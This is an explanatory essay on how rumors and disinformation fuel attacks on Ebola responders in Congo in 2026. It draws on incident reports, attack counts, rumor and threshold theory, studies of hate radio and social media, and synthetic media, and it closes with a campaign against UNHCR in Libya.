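Congo declared the current outbreak on May 15, 2026. In Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri and an early center of the outbreak, residents spoke of a coffin that killed people, according to DW's *How disinformation in Congo is worsening Ebola epidemic* (2026). Ebola spreads at funerals, so the rumor may have started with a reasonable guess if mourners fell ill after a burial. Another rumor held that responders spread the virus through their vehicles' antennas.

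At the end of May a crowd at Mongbwalu's general hospital demanded the bodies of its dead and set fire to a Doctors Without Borders tent. Eighteen suspected patients disappeared in the panic, and the organization withdrew its staff. At about the same time, rioters burned two isolation tents at a treatment center in Rwampara, also in Ituri, after responders stopped relatives from taking away a young man's body. In both places the crowd wanted bodies released. Denial of Ebola probably made the refusal harder to accept, but a family that believed in the virus might have been furious too.

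In June a crowd in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, attacked a Red Cross burial team at a cemetery. People there had heard, locally and online, that the coffin was empty. Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, one of the four volunteers injured, told the BBC that attackers punched him and hit him with spades and machetes. Some in the crowd said Ebola did not exist, and others said the team had come for the money.

The crowd in Bunia was trying to open the coffin, which would have shown whether the rumor was true. The team could not allow this because it would have exposed everyone nearby to the virus, but anyone who believed the rumor would have seen the refusal as an admission. Also in June, men in North Kivu beat a female responder with planks while others stoned a man who appeared to be wearing medical scrubs. The attackers reportedly blamed the two for deaths in their community.

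The attacks continued through the summer. On July 1, people set fire to a treatment center in Bafwabango, in Ituri, and local media reported that a police officer died in clashes over a body. On July 6, unidentified attackers burned part of another center, in Butembo, according to Xinhua's *Attacks leave 45 Ebola response, aid workers wounded in DRC* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Violence Against Ebola Responders Mounts in DRC as Red Cross Condemns Attacks* describes attacks on Red Cross teams on three consecutive days in August. Attackers stoned a Ugandan convoy in Aru on August 17, injured two volunteers at a burial in the village of Malikuti on August 18, and injured three more in Beni on August 19.

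Health Policy Watch also reports that doctors lit a fire outside an Ituri treatment center because their pay was late. Without knowing the motive, a reader could easily mistake the fire for another result of a rumor.

People who publicly supported the response were also in danger. In September attackers in North Kivu beat a politician to death after he urged radio listeners to wash their hands and keep their distance, according to ABC News' *Attackers kill nurse, severely injure health worker responding to Ebola case* (2026). During the previous epidemic, a community radio broadcaster who aired Ebola information for the health ministry was stabbed to death.

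### The nurse in Bafwasende

This epidemic's clearest case of a rumor leading to a killing was in Bafwasende, a town in Tshopo, the province where crowds had killed the survey team a year earlier. On October 24, young men there killed a nurse after accusing him and a colleague of contaminating the town's water sources with Ebola, according to the Congolese station Radio Okapi, in allAfrica's *Un infirmier tué à Bafwasende sur fond de rumeurs liées à Ebola* (2026).

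The fullest account is a Reuters report based on a health official's memo, which The Jerusalem Post published as *One health worker raising Ebola awareness killed, another wounded in Congo*. The nurse had worked at the town's general hospital and had recently begun explaining Ebola to residents. He and a teacher who did the same work had stopped to look at a plot of land. People building a house next door started shouting that the two were "spreading the Ebola virus through people's toilets and rivers". Youths with machetes and batons joined them. The nurse died before help arrived, and the teacher survived with serious wounds. Radio Okapi reports that the police rescued him.

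The Reuters memo dates the attack to Friday, October 23, while Radio Okapi, WHO and the UN give Saturday. allAfrica's *UN Officials Condemn Killing of Nurse in DR Congo* (2026) describes the nurse as responding to an Ebola alert and the attackers as protesters, which is hard to reconcile with a stop at a building site. The Reuters version is probably more accurate because it includes the accusation and how the crowd grew, although it too depends on an official's memo.

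This nurse was well known in Bafwasende, and a local health official told Reuters that nobody could have mistaken him for a stranger. Being local did not protect him, though the earlier Tshopo killings might suggest that strangers are the ones at risk. His work with the response may have mattered more to the crowd than his years at the hospital. Days earlier, according to the memo, a mob had attacked another community worker there and burned his house. Afterward the town's health workers slept at the hospital under police guard.

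Bafwasende's health zone had recorded 19 Ebola cases and nine deaths by then, enough to frighten people, though most residents would not have known any of the patients. Officials blamed rumors and "manipulation" of the population, but Radio Okapi's report does not identify anyone who deliberately started the story.

### Beni, November 29

On November 29 a group of young people in Beni chased the vehicles of visiting Ebola workers, then attacked the Ngongolio Health Center, which the workers had just left. ABC News' *Deaths in Congo's Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) cites witnesses who described stones hitting the windows and then flames. One woman hid under a bed with her sister's newborn. The center does not treat Ebola patients and sends suspected cases elsewhere, so the visit alone may have marked it as part of the response.

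The report mentions misinformation in the epidemic generally, but it does not identify the attackers or a rumor behind this attack. The chase makes anger at the Ebola team a plausible motive, but it is weaker evidence than the accusation that Reuters reported from Bafwasende.

Armed groups were meanwhile killing far more people than the crowds were. On November 5, attackers in Cantine-Aloya, in the Beni area, killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and looted and burned three health facilities. Responders lost touch with more than 1,000 people they were monitoring after contact with a patient, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains "concerning" as violence disrupts response* (2026). A week later, the UN's Ebola coordinator, Julien Harneis, said that the Allied Democratic Forces, an armed group, had recently been killing more people than the virus, according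 to allAfrica's *DR Congo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Armed groups also killed two drivers carrying WHO supplies, according to allAfrica's *Deadly Fighting Derails Ebola Response in DR Congo* (December 6, 2026).

### What the 2026 attack counts measure

Several organizations have published counts for this epidemic, each covering a different period and set of incidents.

| Who counted | Period | Result | What the count covers |
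|---|---|---|---|
| UN humanitarian office | Mid-May to July 8 | 76 incidents, 45 people injured | Ebola responders and other aid workers in three provinces |
| BBC Verify | Mid-May to early July | 12 incidents, 7 of them verified with footage | Community resistance to Ebola control |
| Red Cross | First 100 days | 11 incidents, 12 volunteers injured | Its own volunteers and vehicles |
| UN Ebola coordinator | Six months to August 21 | "More than 260", with eight health workers killed | Attacks or people attacked, depending on the report |
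| Africa CDC | May 15 to November 12 | 31 incidents | Armed attacks, assaults on responders, and facilities burned or targeted |
| WHO | May to November 12 | 81 verified attacks | Attacks on health care |

The figure of 260 needs the most care because it could count either attacks or the health workers attacked. Harneis gave it to reporters on August 21. Health Policy Watch reported it as attacks on health workers, while Radio France Internationale, in allAfrica's *Violence Against Healthcare Workers in DRC Hampers Ebola Response* (2026), reported it as health workers who had been attacked. Both paraphrased him, so their wording does not settle which he meant. The two counts can differ because one attack on a convoy can injure several people.

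The six-month period also began in late February, about 12 weeks before Congo declared the outbreak, and Health Policy Watch's version of the figure covers the whole country. So even if 260 is a count of attacks, it is not the number of attacks on the Ebola response.

WHO's count of attacks rose nearly sevenfold, from 12 in mid-August to 81 in mid-November, while confirmed cases roughly doubled. Violence may have grown faster than the epidemic, but WHO counts an attack only after verifying it, so some of the 81 probably happened before August. Africa CDC's lower figure, given the same day as WHO's and reported in Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response* (2026), includes four armed attacks, 16 assaults on responders, and 11 facilities burned or targeted.

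None of these organizations reports how many attacks followed a rumor. BBC Verify comes closest, because it looked for resistance to Ebola measures and described what people in the crowds believed. It relied partly on social media footage, and its journalists acknowledged that attacks in remote places may go unreported. Its 12 cases also include disputes over bodies where it is unclear how much rumors contributed.

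By August 21 Ebola had killed 43 health workers, compared with eight deaths from violence over a longer period. WHO lists insecurity and community fear among the reasons teams have been reaching only 79 to 84 percent of patients' known contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent.

### What people said online, and what they said in person

The most systematic study of online talk about the epidemic, Insecurity Insight's *Ebola Business* (2026), covers the first days, from May 14 to the morning of May 18. It found 819 public social media posts about the outbreak, mostly on X and Facebook. More than 400 came from the capital, Kinshasa, far from the affected towns. It found no harmful information in the posts themselves, most of which came from news outlets, journalists and health organizations.

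The comments were much worse. The analysts downloaded 93 high-engagement posts and the 1,246 comments beneath them. About 35 percent of the comments contained a harmful or misleading narrative. About 15 percent contained open hate speech or death wishes against ethnic groups, mainly Rwandans and Tutsi, and about 12 percent denied that Ebola existed or accused the authorities of making it up.

Other comments accused officials of inventing or exploiting the outbreak to steal donors' money, described the virus as a biological weapon, or claimed that the government wanted to delay elections. Several called Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the virologist who heads Congo's biomedical research institute, a fraud. Many of these ideas had already circulated in 2018.

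Insecurity Insight found no clear calls to attack health workers or obstruct contact tracing, and no sign of a coordinated campaign. It judged the main risk to be a loss of trust, less acute than organized obstruction but possibly longer lasting. Within two weeks crowds had burned the tents in Mongbwalu and Rwampara.

This suggests that public posts give poor early warning of where a crowd will gather. It does not show that the analysts misread the comments, since they were studying a national conversation and the fires grew out of local disputes over particular bodies. The briefing also excluded closed groups, and its analysts described it as an early snapshot that needed follow-up.

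Some of the more serious claims spread through private messages. Ange Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking group Balobaki Check, told DW about WhatsApp messages alleging that President Félix Tshisekedi and Muyembe were plotting to wipe out the population of the east. Her team found no evidence for the claim. Nobody outside those chats can say how many people read it or whether any of them later attacked a responder.

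Much of the talk never went online. Gold miners told Kasongo that a trader who wanted more gold might use mystical means to eliminate his competitors, which gave them an explanation for the deaths other than a virus. In the 2018–20 epidemic, people heard rumors from clerics, traditional healers, village chiefs and even health professionals, according to Onyeneho and colleagues. One commenter in Insecurity Insight's sample complained that people in the affected area had trouble with social media and got only a few minutes of radio news at a time.

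Researchers can search public posts but have no record of conversations at a market or a funeral, so a count based on the available evidence will exaggerate the share of rumors that spread online. Insecurity Insight's study of the 2018–20 epidemic found that social media had at times stirred up distrust and possibly incited violence, but that its importance varied greatly from one community to another.

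When reports of the 2026 attacks describe an accusation, people mostly heard it from those around them. The Bunia rumor spread both locally and online. In Bafwasende, the builders shouted the accusation across a plot of land, and Reuters does not report where they first heard it. AI-made videos about Ebola have also circulated during this epidemic, but none of the reports of these attacks mentions one.

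## How a rumor turns into an attack

Most rumors about responders lead to no violence at all. When one does, five things usually happen along the way:

1. People suffer a harm they cannot explain, or believe they have. Children vomit after a vaccination, or three members of a family die within a week.
2. Someone offers an explanation that blames a person or group, such as the vaccinators or the burial team.
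3. The claim spreads.
4. Enough people believe it, or think it might be true.
5. A crowd gathers and acts on it.

A rumor can stop short of causing an attack at any of these steps. A family that blames the deaths on bad luck has nobody to attack, and a village that believes the worst about a burial team may only refuse to let it in.

Suppose one in five accusations spreads beyond the neighborhood where it began, people widely believe half of those, and a crowd acts on one in a hundred of the ones they believe. A thousand accusations would then lead to one attack. Doubling the number that spread would lead to two attacks, but only if people believed the extra accusations as readily and acted on them as often. They might not, because the accusations that used to stay local may have been less convincing.

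Acting on a rumor also makes it more believable to others, which is how a rumor cascade grows. When the parents in Peshawar rushed their children to the hospital because of the rumor, every neighbor who saw them leave had a new reason to believe it.

### Importance times ambiguity

In 1946, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a "basic law of rumor". As *Rumors Have Rules* in Issues in Science and Technology explains it, the strength of a rumor is proportional to how much the subject matters to the listener, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. Because the two are multiplied, a rumor needs both. A fatal road accident in front of 50 witnesses matters a great deal to the village but leaves little to guess about. An Ebola death matters just as much, but the body is sealed in a bag, so the family has to guess what happened.

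The rule is less exact than it looks. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work rather than deriving it from studies of rumors, and importance and ambiguity have no units, so nobody can check whether doubling one of them doubles the rumor. The rule also leaves out trust, which later researchers added, drawing on the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani. A laboratory result doesn't remove the ambiguity for someone who thinks the laboratory is part of the plot.

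The rule covers only how much people will talk. It cannot predict whom they will blame, or whether anyone will pick up a stone.

### The threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is about the last step, the decision to join in. Joining a riot is safer when many others have joined, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. People differ in what share of the group must already be rioting before they join, and Granovetter called this share a person's threshold. Someone with a threshold of zero will start rioting alone.

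Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

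If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next is *r*(*t*+1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which happens only at 100 percent in the original crowd but at 1 percent in the altered one.

Granovetter imagined two crowds that differ by a single person, with newspapers reporting one as a crowd of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Likewise, a village where a crowd killed a nurse may not have hated the response more than the next village did.

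Granovetter also applied the idea of thresholds to rumors. Some people repeat a story after hearing it once, and others only after hearing it from several people. A rumor that ends in an attack has passed through two sets of thresholds, one for repeating it and another for acting on it.

### What a rumor does to thresholds

In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, all 100 people riot if a rumor lowers everybody's threshold by one. They also all riot if the rumor affects only one of the two people with a threshold of 2, lowering it to 1. But if it lowers the thresholds of the 50 most cautious people by ten each, still only one person riots. The outcome depends on whom the rumor affects, and a small number of people can be enough.

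A rumor could make people more willing to attack by alarming them. A father who thinks a health team will poison the next child sees waiting as dangerous. A rumor can also make violence seem permitted. If a preacher or an official repeats the accusation, listeners may conclude that nobody will punish them, or that attacking is self-defense.

The arrival of a team can also supply a visible target. A hundred angry people sitting at home cannot see one another, so none of them sees enough others ready to act to be willing to join in. When a marked vehicle arrives, or strangers in high-visibility vests like the survey team in Tshopo, people come out to look and can see who else is angry.

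Similar rumors in similar towns can end very differently. The outcome may depend on whether one reckless young man was at home that afternoon, or on whether the people most ready to follow him could see him. Someone planning a vaccination campaign cannot find out either in advance.

Granovetter's model exaggerates how much one missing person can change what a crowd does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that his article included no empirical test and that his rioters never act on impulse. They replaced his fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that a person very rarely joins when participation is far below their threshold, joins half the time when it is exactly at the threshold, and almost always joins when it is far above. This small amount of randomness made simulated crowds much less sensitive to one missing person and their outcomes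 more predictable.

If everyone in a crowd has a threshold of 1, Granovetter's rules produce no riot, because each person waits for someone else to start. With some randomness added to the rules, someone eventually starts anyway and the rest join in. This is more likely in a larger crowd, so a large funeral crowd may be more dangerous than a small one in the same mood. That inference comes from simulations, not from records of funerals.

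### Hate radio in Rwanda

It is hard to show that a message made people violent, because violent people may seek out violent messages. The most ambitious attempt concerns the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station set up by Hutu extremists, urged listeners to exterminate the Tutsi.

Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide* (2014) used the country's hills as a natural experiment. A hill between a village and the radio transmitter blocks the signal, and the hill's position has nothing to do with how the villagers feel about their neighbors. He studied 1,065 villages, comparing those within the same commune, a local district, and adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people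 local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organized militia violence and 432,000 for less organized violence.

A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM radio coverage was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participation in the genocide. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM.

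The broadcasts added an estimated 6,000 militia members in villages that could receive them, and another 16,000 because neighboring villages could. They also made it clear that the government wanted people to join in the killing and would not punish them for it, so the broadcasts may have worked as much by giving permission as by spreading hatred.

Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that being able to receive a station is not the same as listening to it. About 34 percent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 percent of the population had reception. People carried radios to work, often on hillsides where the signal was better, and gathered at houses and bars that had one. Danning also describes a militia member who spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then came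 down and told people what he had heard.

Danning then tested whether radio reception helps to predict where people took part. His full model picked the village with more perpetrators from a random pair 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent when he left out radio reception. He also cites interviews with 210 convicted or confessed perpetrators, most of whom said local people had recruited them, and notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

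These objections weaken the estimate but do not refute it. If reception is a noisy measure of listening, the noise would normally make the effect look smaller than it was, although Danning gives reasons why the errors might not be random. The broadcasts could account for a tenth of the participation and still add very little to a ranking of villages. Danning accepts that they probably had some effect. It is reasonable to believe that RTLM increased the killing and to treat the figure of 51,000 as rough. Both researchers describe a broadcast that reached many people by word of mouth.

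### Social media and attacks on minorities

Studies of social media have used a different natural experiment, outages. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks. About two-thirds of the incidents were damage to property, and 534 were assaults. They measured weekly hostility online by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and local exposure by the share of residents who were active on that page.

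In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places with more of these users. For two cities one standard deviation apart in exposure, the additional rise was about 35 percent of the average attack rate. The link disappeared when Facebook or the local internet went down. If the posts had merely reflected local anger, the attacks should have continued during the outages. The economists argue that social media spreads hatred that already has other causes, rather than creating it "out of thin air". The published version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), adds that the far-right posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports.

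Research from other countries has reached similar conclusions. In Russia, *Social media and xenophobia* found that wider use of social media led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which is consistent with social media helping people find accomplices.

*Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) analyzed 22.4 million posts from Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists in India. Attacks on Muslims and Christians were more frequent on days after users had posted more hashtags of a Hindu religious slogan that nationalists have adopted, and less frequent after more hashtags invoking Kabir, a saint associated with harmony between religions. Both patterns disappeared during internet outages. The main analysis covers only 99 attacks, some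 of them harassment without physical violence, so the exact estimates are fragile.

The Indian result suggests that correcting facts may not always prevent violence, because the slogans made no factual claims to correct. They may have worked by showing people how many others felt as they did, which in Granovetter's terms would bring some of them closer to their thresholds. Schutte and colleagues also cite research on Myanmar, where access to Facebook seems to have reduced conflict overall and increased violence only in places with high ethnic tension.

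Mob violence in Bangladesh is a closer parallel to the attacks on responders. In October 2021, reports spread on social media that a copy of the Quran had been found on the lap of an idol in a makeshift Hindu temple. Over the following week, mobs vandalized more than 120 temples and places of worship, and at least ten people died, according to *Sociological perspectives of social media, rumors, and attacks on minorities*. The paper describes these events without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the violence would have happened if the news had spread only by word of mouth.

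### How far this carries over to responders

None of these studies counted attacks on responders. The victims they examined were minorities whom many of the attackers had disliked for years, while a vaccinator may be a neighbor whom people welcomed last month. RTLM broadcast for a year with the government's backing, whereas the Tshopo rumor lasted for days before the killings and the authorities opposed it, though slowly. Most people in Germany could have seen the posts on Facebook, but many people in parts of Ituri could not.

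State backing may be the most important of these differences. Rwandan listeners learned that the government would not punish them, and it kept that promise until the rebels overthrew it, with prosecutions coming years later. Congolese and Pakistani officials generally support the response and sometimes prosecute attackers, so any sense of permission has to come from elsewhere, such as a pastor, a local politician or having seen that killers usually go free.

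The findings from Rwanda that carry over are fairly modest. Messages can increase violence, even among people who never received them directly, and the effect is strongest where hostility already exists. The size of the effect does not carry over, so the 10 percent figure from Rwanda should not be applied to attacks on Ebola teams. Even in Rwanda, that figure covers the whole country and can't be used to identify which killers would have stayed at home without the radio.

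### Mistrust as a cause of both

Rumors and attacks may occur together simply because distrust causes both. Suppose that soldiers have robbed a village, aid money has disappeared, and a foreign team has arrived to deal with a disease that worries the villagers less than measles does. The villagers are then more likely to believe that the team steals organs, and more likely to stone its car. Rumors and attacks would appear in the same places even if no rumor had ever caused an attack. Removing one rumor would achieve little, because people who distrusted the team would soon believe another.

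Congolese research gives this explanation a good deal of support. Muzembo, Ntontolo and colleagues (2020), in *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*, interviewed 110 people across the country in August and September 2019. People in the affected areas thought outside responders were deliberately spreading Ebola to make money. They wanted responders who spoke local languages, and they complained that the response ignored their other problems. The researchers also found that the response had excluded some community leaders and that people distrusted politicians and hospitals.

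Only ten of the 110 participants lived in the Kivus, where the epidemic was, and the researchers note that Ebola had not directly affected any of those ten. They also quote a man who said a burial team had overruled him after his wife died of Ebola, but they don't make clear where he lived. The study is a better record of what Congolese people in general had heard than of what people thought in the towns where the attacks happened.

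Violence against health workers also has everyday causes. *Violence against health care workers in a crisis context* (Makali, Lembebu and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 590 health workers in North and South Kivu in February 2021. About 46 percent had experienced violence in the previous 12 months. Of those, 93 percent reported verbal abuse, 11 percent an assault with bare hands and 5 percent a stabbing. The aggressors were mostly patients' relatives (58 percent) and patients themselves (33 percent). Ten percent of the victims named a member of an armed group. In interviews, health workers attributed the violence to patient deaths, disputed bills and rivalries between colleagues, as well as disinformation about Ebola and Covid-19.

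Two of the accounts show how these causes mix. One health worker recalled a nurse whose killers had accused her of "eating 'dirty' money" from the Ebola response. Another described a case that took place entirely inside one hospital. After a patient's unexplained death, staff told the family which colleague was to blame, and the relatives turned on that person. The researchers chose the facilities for convenience and questioned the staff who were present, so the accounts don't include anyone who had died or quit after an attack.

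The Centre for Information Resilience, a group that verifies online footage, gives several reasons for mistrust in the current epidemic: the embezzlement of aid money meant for displaced people, 80 alleged cases of sexual abuse by responders during the 2018–20 epidemic, and years of war and gold mining that have brought local people little. In one video it collected, civilians in Ituri reportedly stop a World Food Programme helicopter from landing with medical supplies. The group acknowledges that researchers can rarely trace an online post to someone who has lived through an outbreak.

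Mistrust explains well why attacks happen in Ituri and not in Denmark, but it is worse at explaining why they happen on a particular day to particular people. The villages in Tshopo had distrusted outsiders for years without killing a survey team, and the attackers there accused their victims of causing an illness that people had begun to talk about only days earlier. The studies from Russia and Myanmar fit an explanation that combines mistrust and rumors, in which mistrust makes a place dangerous and a rumor determines when attacks happen and who is attacked.

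### Would it have happened without the rumor?

One way to judge whether a rumor caused an attack is to ask whether the attack would probably have happened without it. If so, the rumor was not the cause, even if people were repeating it at the time. For the killings in Tshopo and Bafwasende, it is hard to think of another reason why the crowds would have attacked those people, but other cases are less clear.

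On December 6, 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, announced that attackers had killed two men carrying Ebola supplies in eastern Congo. ABC News' *Ebola relief supply workers killed in Congo armed attack, WHO chief says* (2026) reports that the men worked for a transport company that WHO uses. The article lists false claims that Ebola does not exist among several obstacles to the response, but it reports no accusation against the two men. Armed groups in the region attack all sorts of people on the roads, so the killings would probably have happened without any rumor. Only evidence that the attackers chose this vehicle for its cargo would change that conclusion.

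Attacks by families who come for a body are harder to attribute to rumor. In one of the May 2026 attacks, people stormed a clinic to recover a relative for a traditional burial after staff had told them it was too dangerous, according to Michigan Public's *Why are people attacking Ebola clinics?* The relatives were right that the clinic had the body and was refusing to give it up, and they would probably have come without any rumor.

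But rumors that clinics kill their patients were also circulating, and neighbors with no body to recover might have joined because of them. The rumors might then have turned a group of ten angry relatives into a crowd of 200 with matches. A rumor can affect the size, timing or victims of a confrontation that would have happened without it.

Doctors lit a fire outside a treatment center in Ituri because their pay was late. This is the easiest case to classify. They acted on a true grievance rather than a rumor, so the fire counts as an attack on the response but not as one caused by a rumor.

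Unpaid wages can still contribute to a rumor indirectly. A health official told Muzembo and colleagues that the 2018 epidemic may have begun in May, almost three months before it was declared, and that nobody reported it because surveillance staff were on strike over their salaries. If that is right, people in North Kivu spent weeks watching relatives die with no official explanation, and the chain from rumor to attack starts with that kind of harm.

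Aid organizations admit that the causal chain from harmful information to its effects is "frustratingly difficult to establish", as CDAC Network's *Everyone's problem, no one's job* (2026) puts it. CDAC is a network of organizations that work on communication with people in crises. Its article explains that harmful content often disappears quickly, and that its effects may not look like information problems when they appear offline.

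The same article opens with an AI-generated image that falsely suggested a school in Iran had a military use, and with a strike on a real school the next day, February 28, 2026. It concludes that harmful information can now, "it seems", determine who lives and who dies, but it gives no evidence that whoever ordered the strike had seen the image. As with the radio program in Kano, the case for a connection rests on the short time between the two events.

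## Synthetic media: fabricated pictures, voices and videos

The AI-generated image of the Iranian school was synthetic media. Staged scenes, like the hospital video from Peshawar, and miscaptioned footage are older ways to mislead people and don't require AI. In the documented cases, staged and miscaptioned videos have done far more harm to vaccinators than generated ones.

### Old clips with new captions

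On September 15, 2025, Pakistan began vaccinating girls against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, aiming to reach 13 million of them. The next day an X user posted a 16-second video of schoolgirls in distress, in which a man calls the vaccine poison. The girls and their distress were real, but Amjad (2025), in *Old, unrelated video falsely linked to HPV vaccination campaign*, traced the footage to May 2024, when police in Mirpur, in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, fired tear gas at protesting traders and some of it reportedly landed in a school. A journalist had uploaded the footage at the time. The X post had about 48,000 views, and the TikTok version had more than 21 million.

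A second Pakistani example was closer to the truth. On December 9, an X user posted clips of sick children from the Khyber district and asked whether the polio drops were bad. According to Geo Fact Check's *Debunking polio vaccine myths causing panic on social media*, the children had taken deworming tablets on an empty stomach during a government campaign the month before. Eight had fainted, all of them older than five, and polio drops are only for children under five. The tablets are visible in the video. Still, a government health campaign had made children in that district ill, so a parent who believed the caption was wrong only about which medicine was responsible.

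Footage about aid organizations is often miscaptioned too. IFRC reports that a clip known as the "cash-in-trunks" video has resurfaced in various countries since 2011, although the International Committee of the Red Cross has always denied that it is real. People have also reposted videos of fires in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh as if they showed communal attacks in India.

Exposing a miscaptioned clip usually means finding the original. One copy from May 2024 proved that the girls in Mirpur had not reacted to a vaccine that arrived 16 months later.

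### What generated media adds

A generated clip has no original, so a fact-checker who searches for earlier copies finds nothing, just as they would for a genuine video shot an hour ago. The fact-checker then has to rely on visible flaws in the clip, the history of the account that posted it, and people who were at the scene.

Visual flaws, watermarks and the source of a video are sometimes enough to show that it is fabricated. In March 2026, during the Israeli and US war with Iran, videos appeared that showed Filipino workers in the Gulf sobbing and asking to go home. VERA Files' *Videos of crying OFWs in Middle East AI-GENERATED* (2026) found visual flaws in all of them and traced several to a Facebook page that publishes only AI-made clips. One still had the watermark of Sora, a video generator. The people in the clips were invented, but their situation was believable because the war was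 real and some Filipino workers probably did want to leave. Those who posted the clips made little effort to hide that they were AI-made, and fact-checkers cannot count on others being as careless.

Generative AI also lets a liar fabricate statements by a particular person. Old footage can show a named doctor confessing to poisoning children only if the doctor once said something similar on camera. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people verify footage, calls the impersonation of people a critical risk for aid work because so much depends on the credibility of local leaders. A cloned voice could be as familiar to listeners as the pastors were to viewers in Tshopo, and a liar could use it without the speaker's consent.

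Viewers can often recognize footage from abroad because the people in it speak the wrong language. Generated speech can remove that clue, though less reliably in many of the languages spoken where crowds have attacked responders.

Gregory also reports that people are increasingly making small changes to genuine pictures to discredit someone. These pictures have an original, so a side-by-side comparison can expose them.

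These advantages may not matter much for a rumor about vaccine injuries. Children fall ill every day and someone nearby usually has a phone, so anyone who wants a video of sick schoolgirls can find a real one. The 21 million views suggest that viewers do not need anything better. Generated media helps most when the lie has to show a particular person or an event that never happened.

### The campaign against the UN refugee agency in Libya

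In 2026, during a campaign in Libya against the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, protesters closed its office in the capital, Tripoli, and deepfakes of its representative circulated online.

The campaign grew out of a rumor that UNHCR was settling migrants in Libya permanently. The UN says it has no such program. But Libya has long been a transit country for people trying to reach Europe, and UNHCR's *Libya Operational Update* (2025) estimated that 412,000 Sudanese refugees had arrived there since the war in Sudan began.

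Some facts made the rumor plausible. UNHCR does run a program called resettlement, but it takes refugees out of Libya to other countries. In the first nine months of 2025, 862 refugees left through resettlement, evacuation and similar routes, while 104,069 were registered with the agency in Tripoli. UNHCR has worked in Libya since 1991 without a signed agreement that defines its role. The Libyan rights group Human Rights Solidarity argues in *On the Escalating Campaign Against Migrants, Refugees, and UNHCR in Libya* (2026) that the lack of an agreement encouraged the belief that nobody oversees the agency.

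People were already protesting over the rumor in 2025. UNHCR reported that in the last week of September a coordinated movement on Facebook and TikTok accused it and other aid organizations of settling migrants, and that some posts incited violence. On September 26, crowds in three cities demanded deportations. In one of them, Misrata, residents attacked a market run by refugees and migrants.

On May 14, 2026, residents of al-Sarraj, the Tripoli district where UNHCR has its office, gathered outside and demanded that it leave. Three days later they gave it ten days to close, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Anti-migrant sentiment on the rise as protesters demand UNHCR relocation from Tripoli* (2026). On May 30 the district's social council called on all Libyans to protest on June 4 and described expelling the agency as a "national duty", according to Libya Security Monitor's *Renewed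 efforts to force UNHCR to relocate* (2026). According to the same report, the foreign ministry responded that it too opposed settling migrants, and asked people to protest peacefully and respect diplomatic missions. The labor ministry said that claims about housing for migrants had no basis.

Several hundred people came to the office on June 4, chanted "No to Settlement" and blocked the entrances with mounds of sand while police protected the compound. A larger crowd, probably more than 1,000, then gathered at the headquarters of the UN's political mission elsewhere in the city and broke through the outer perimeter. Libya Security Monitor's *Protesters attack UNHCR & UNSMIL HQs in Tripoli* (2026) reports that there were no clashes there because the UN guards withdrew to an inner gate. But Hanna Tetteh, who heads the mission and would have had its guards' reports, told the UN Security Council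 that protesters had damaged the gates, dumped construction debris and thrown stones at the guards (*Remarks of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General for Libya*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if people threw stones as the guards pulled back.

Protesters moved on to other UN offices, and on June 16 they blocked the Tripoli office of IOM, the UN's migration agency, with earth, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Tetteh warns about hostility & violence towards migrants* (2026). In August, Tetteh told the Security Council that the long closure of UNHCR's office had further limited refugees' access to protection services, according to Libya Security Monitor's *UN warns about anti-migrant rhetoric & violence in Libya* (2026). Four days later, members of the "No to Settlement" movement returned to the UNHCR office, forced staff off the premises and welded the gates shut,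 according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Protesters shut down UNHCR office in Libya's Tripoli again over migrant concerns* (2026).

On September 7, men stormed an IOM service center, intimidated staff and migrants, and drove them out, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Protestors storm IOM offices & intimidate staff & migrants* (2026). The men also damaged furniture and walled up the entrance, according to *Le local de l'Office international des Migrations à Tripoli saccagé* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica.

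### What the deepfakes did in Libya

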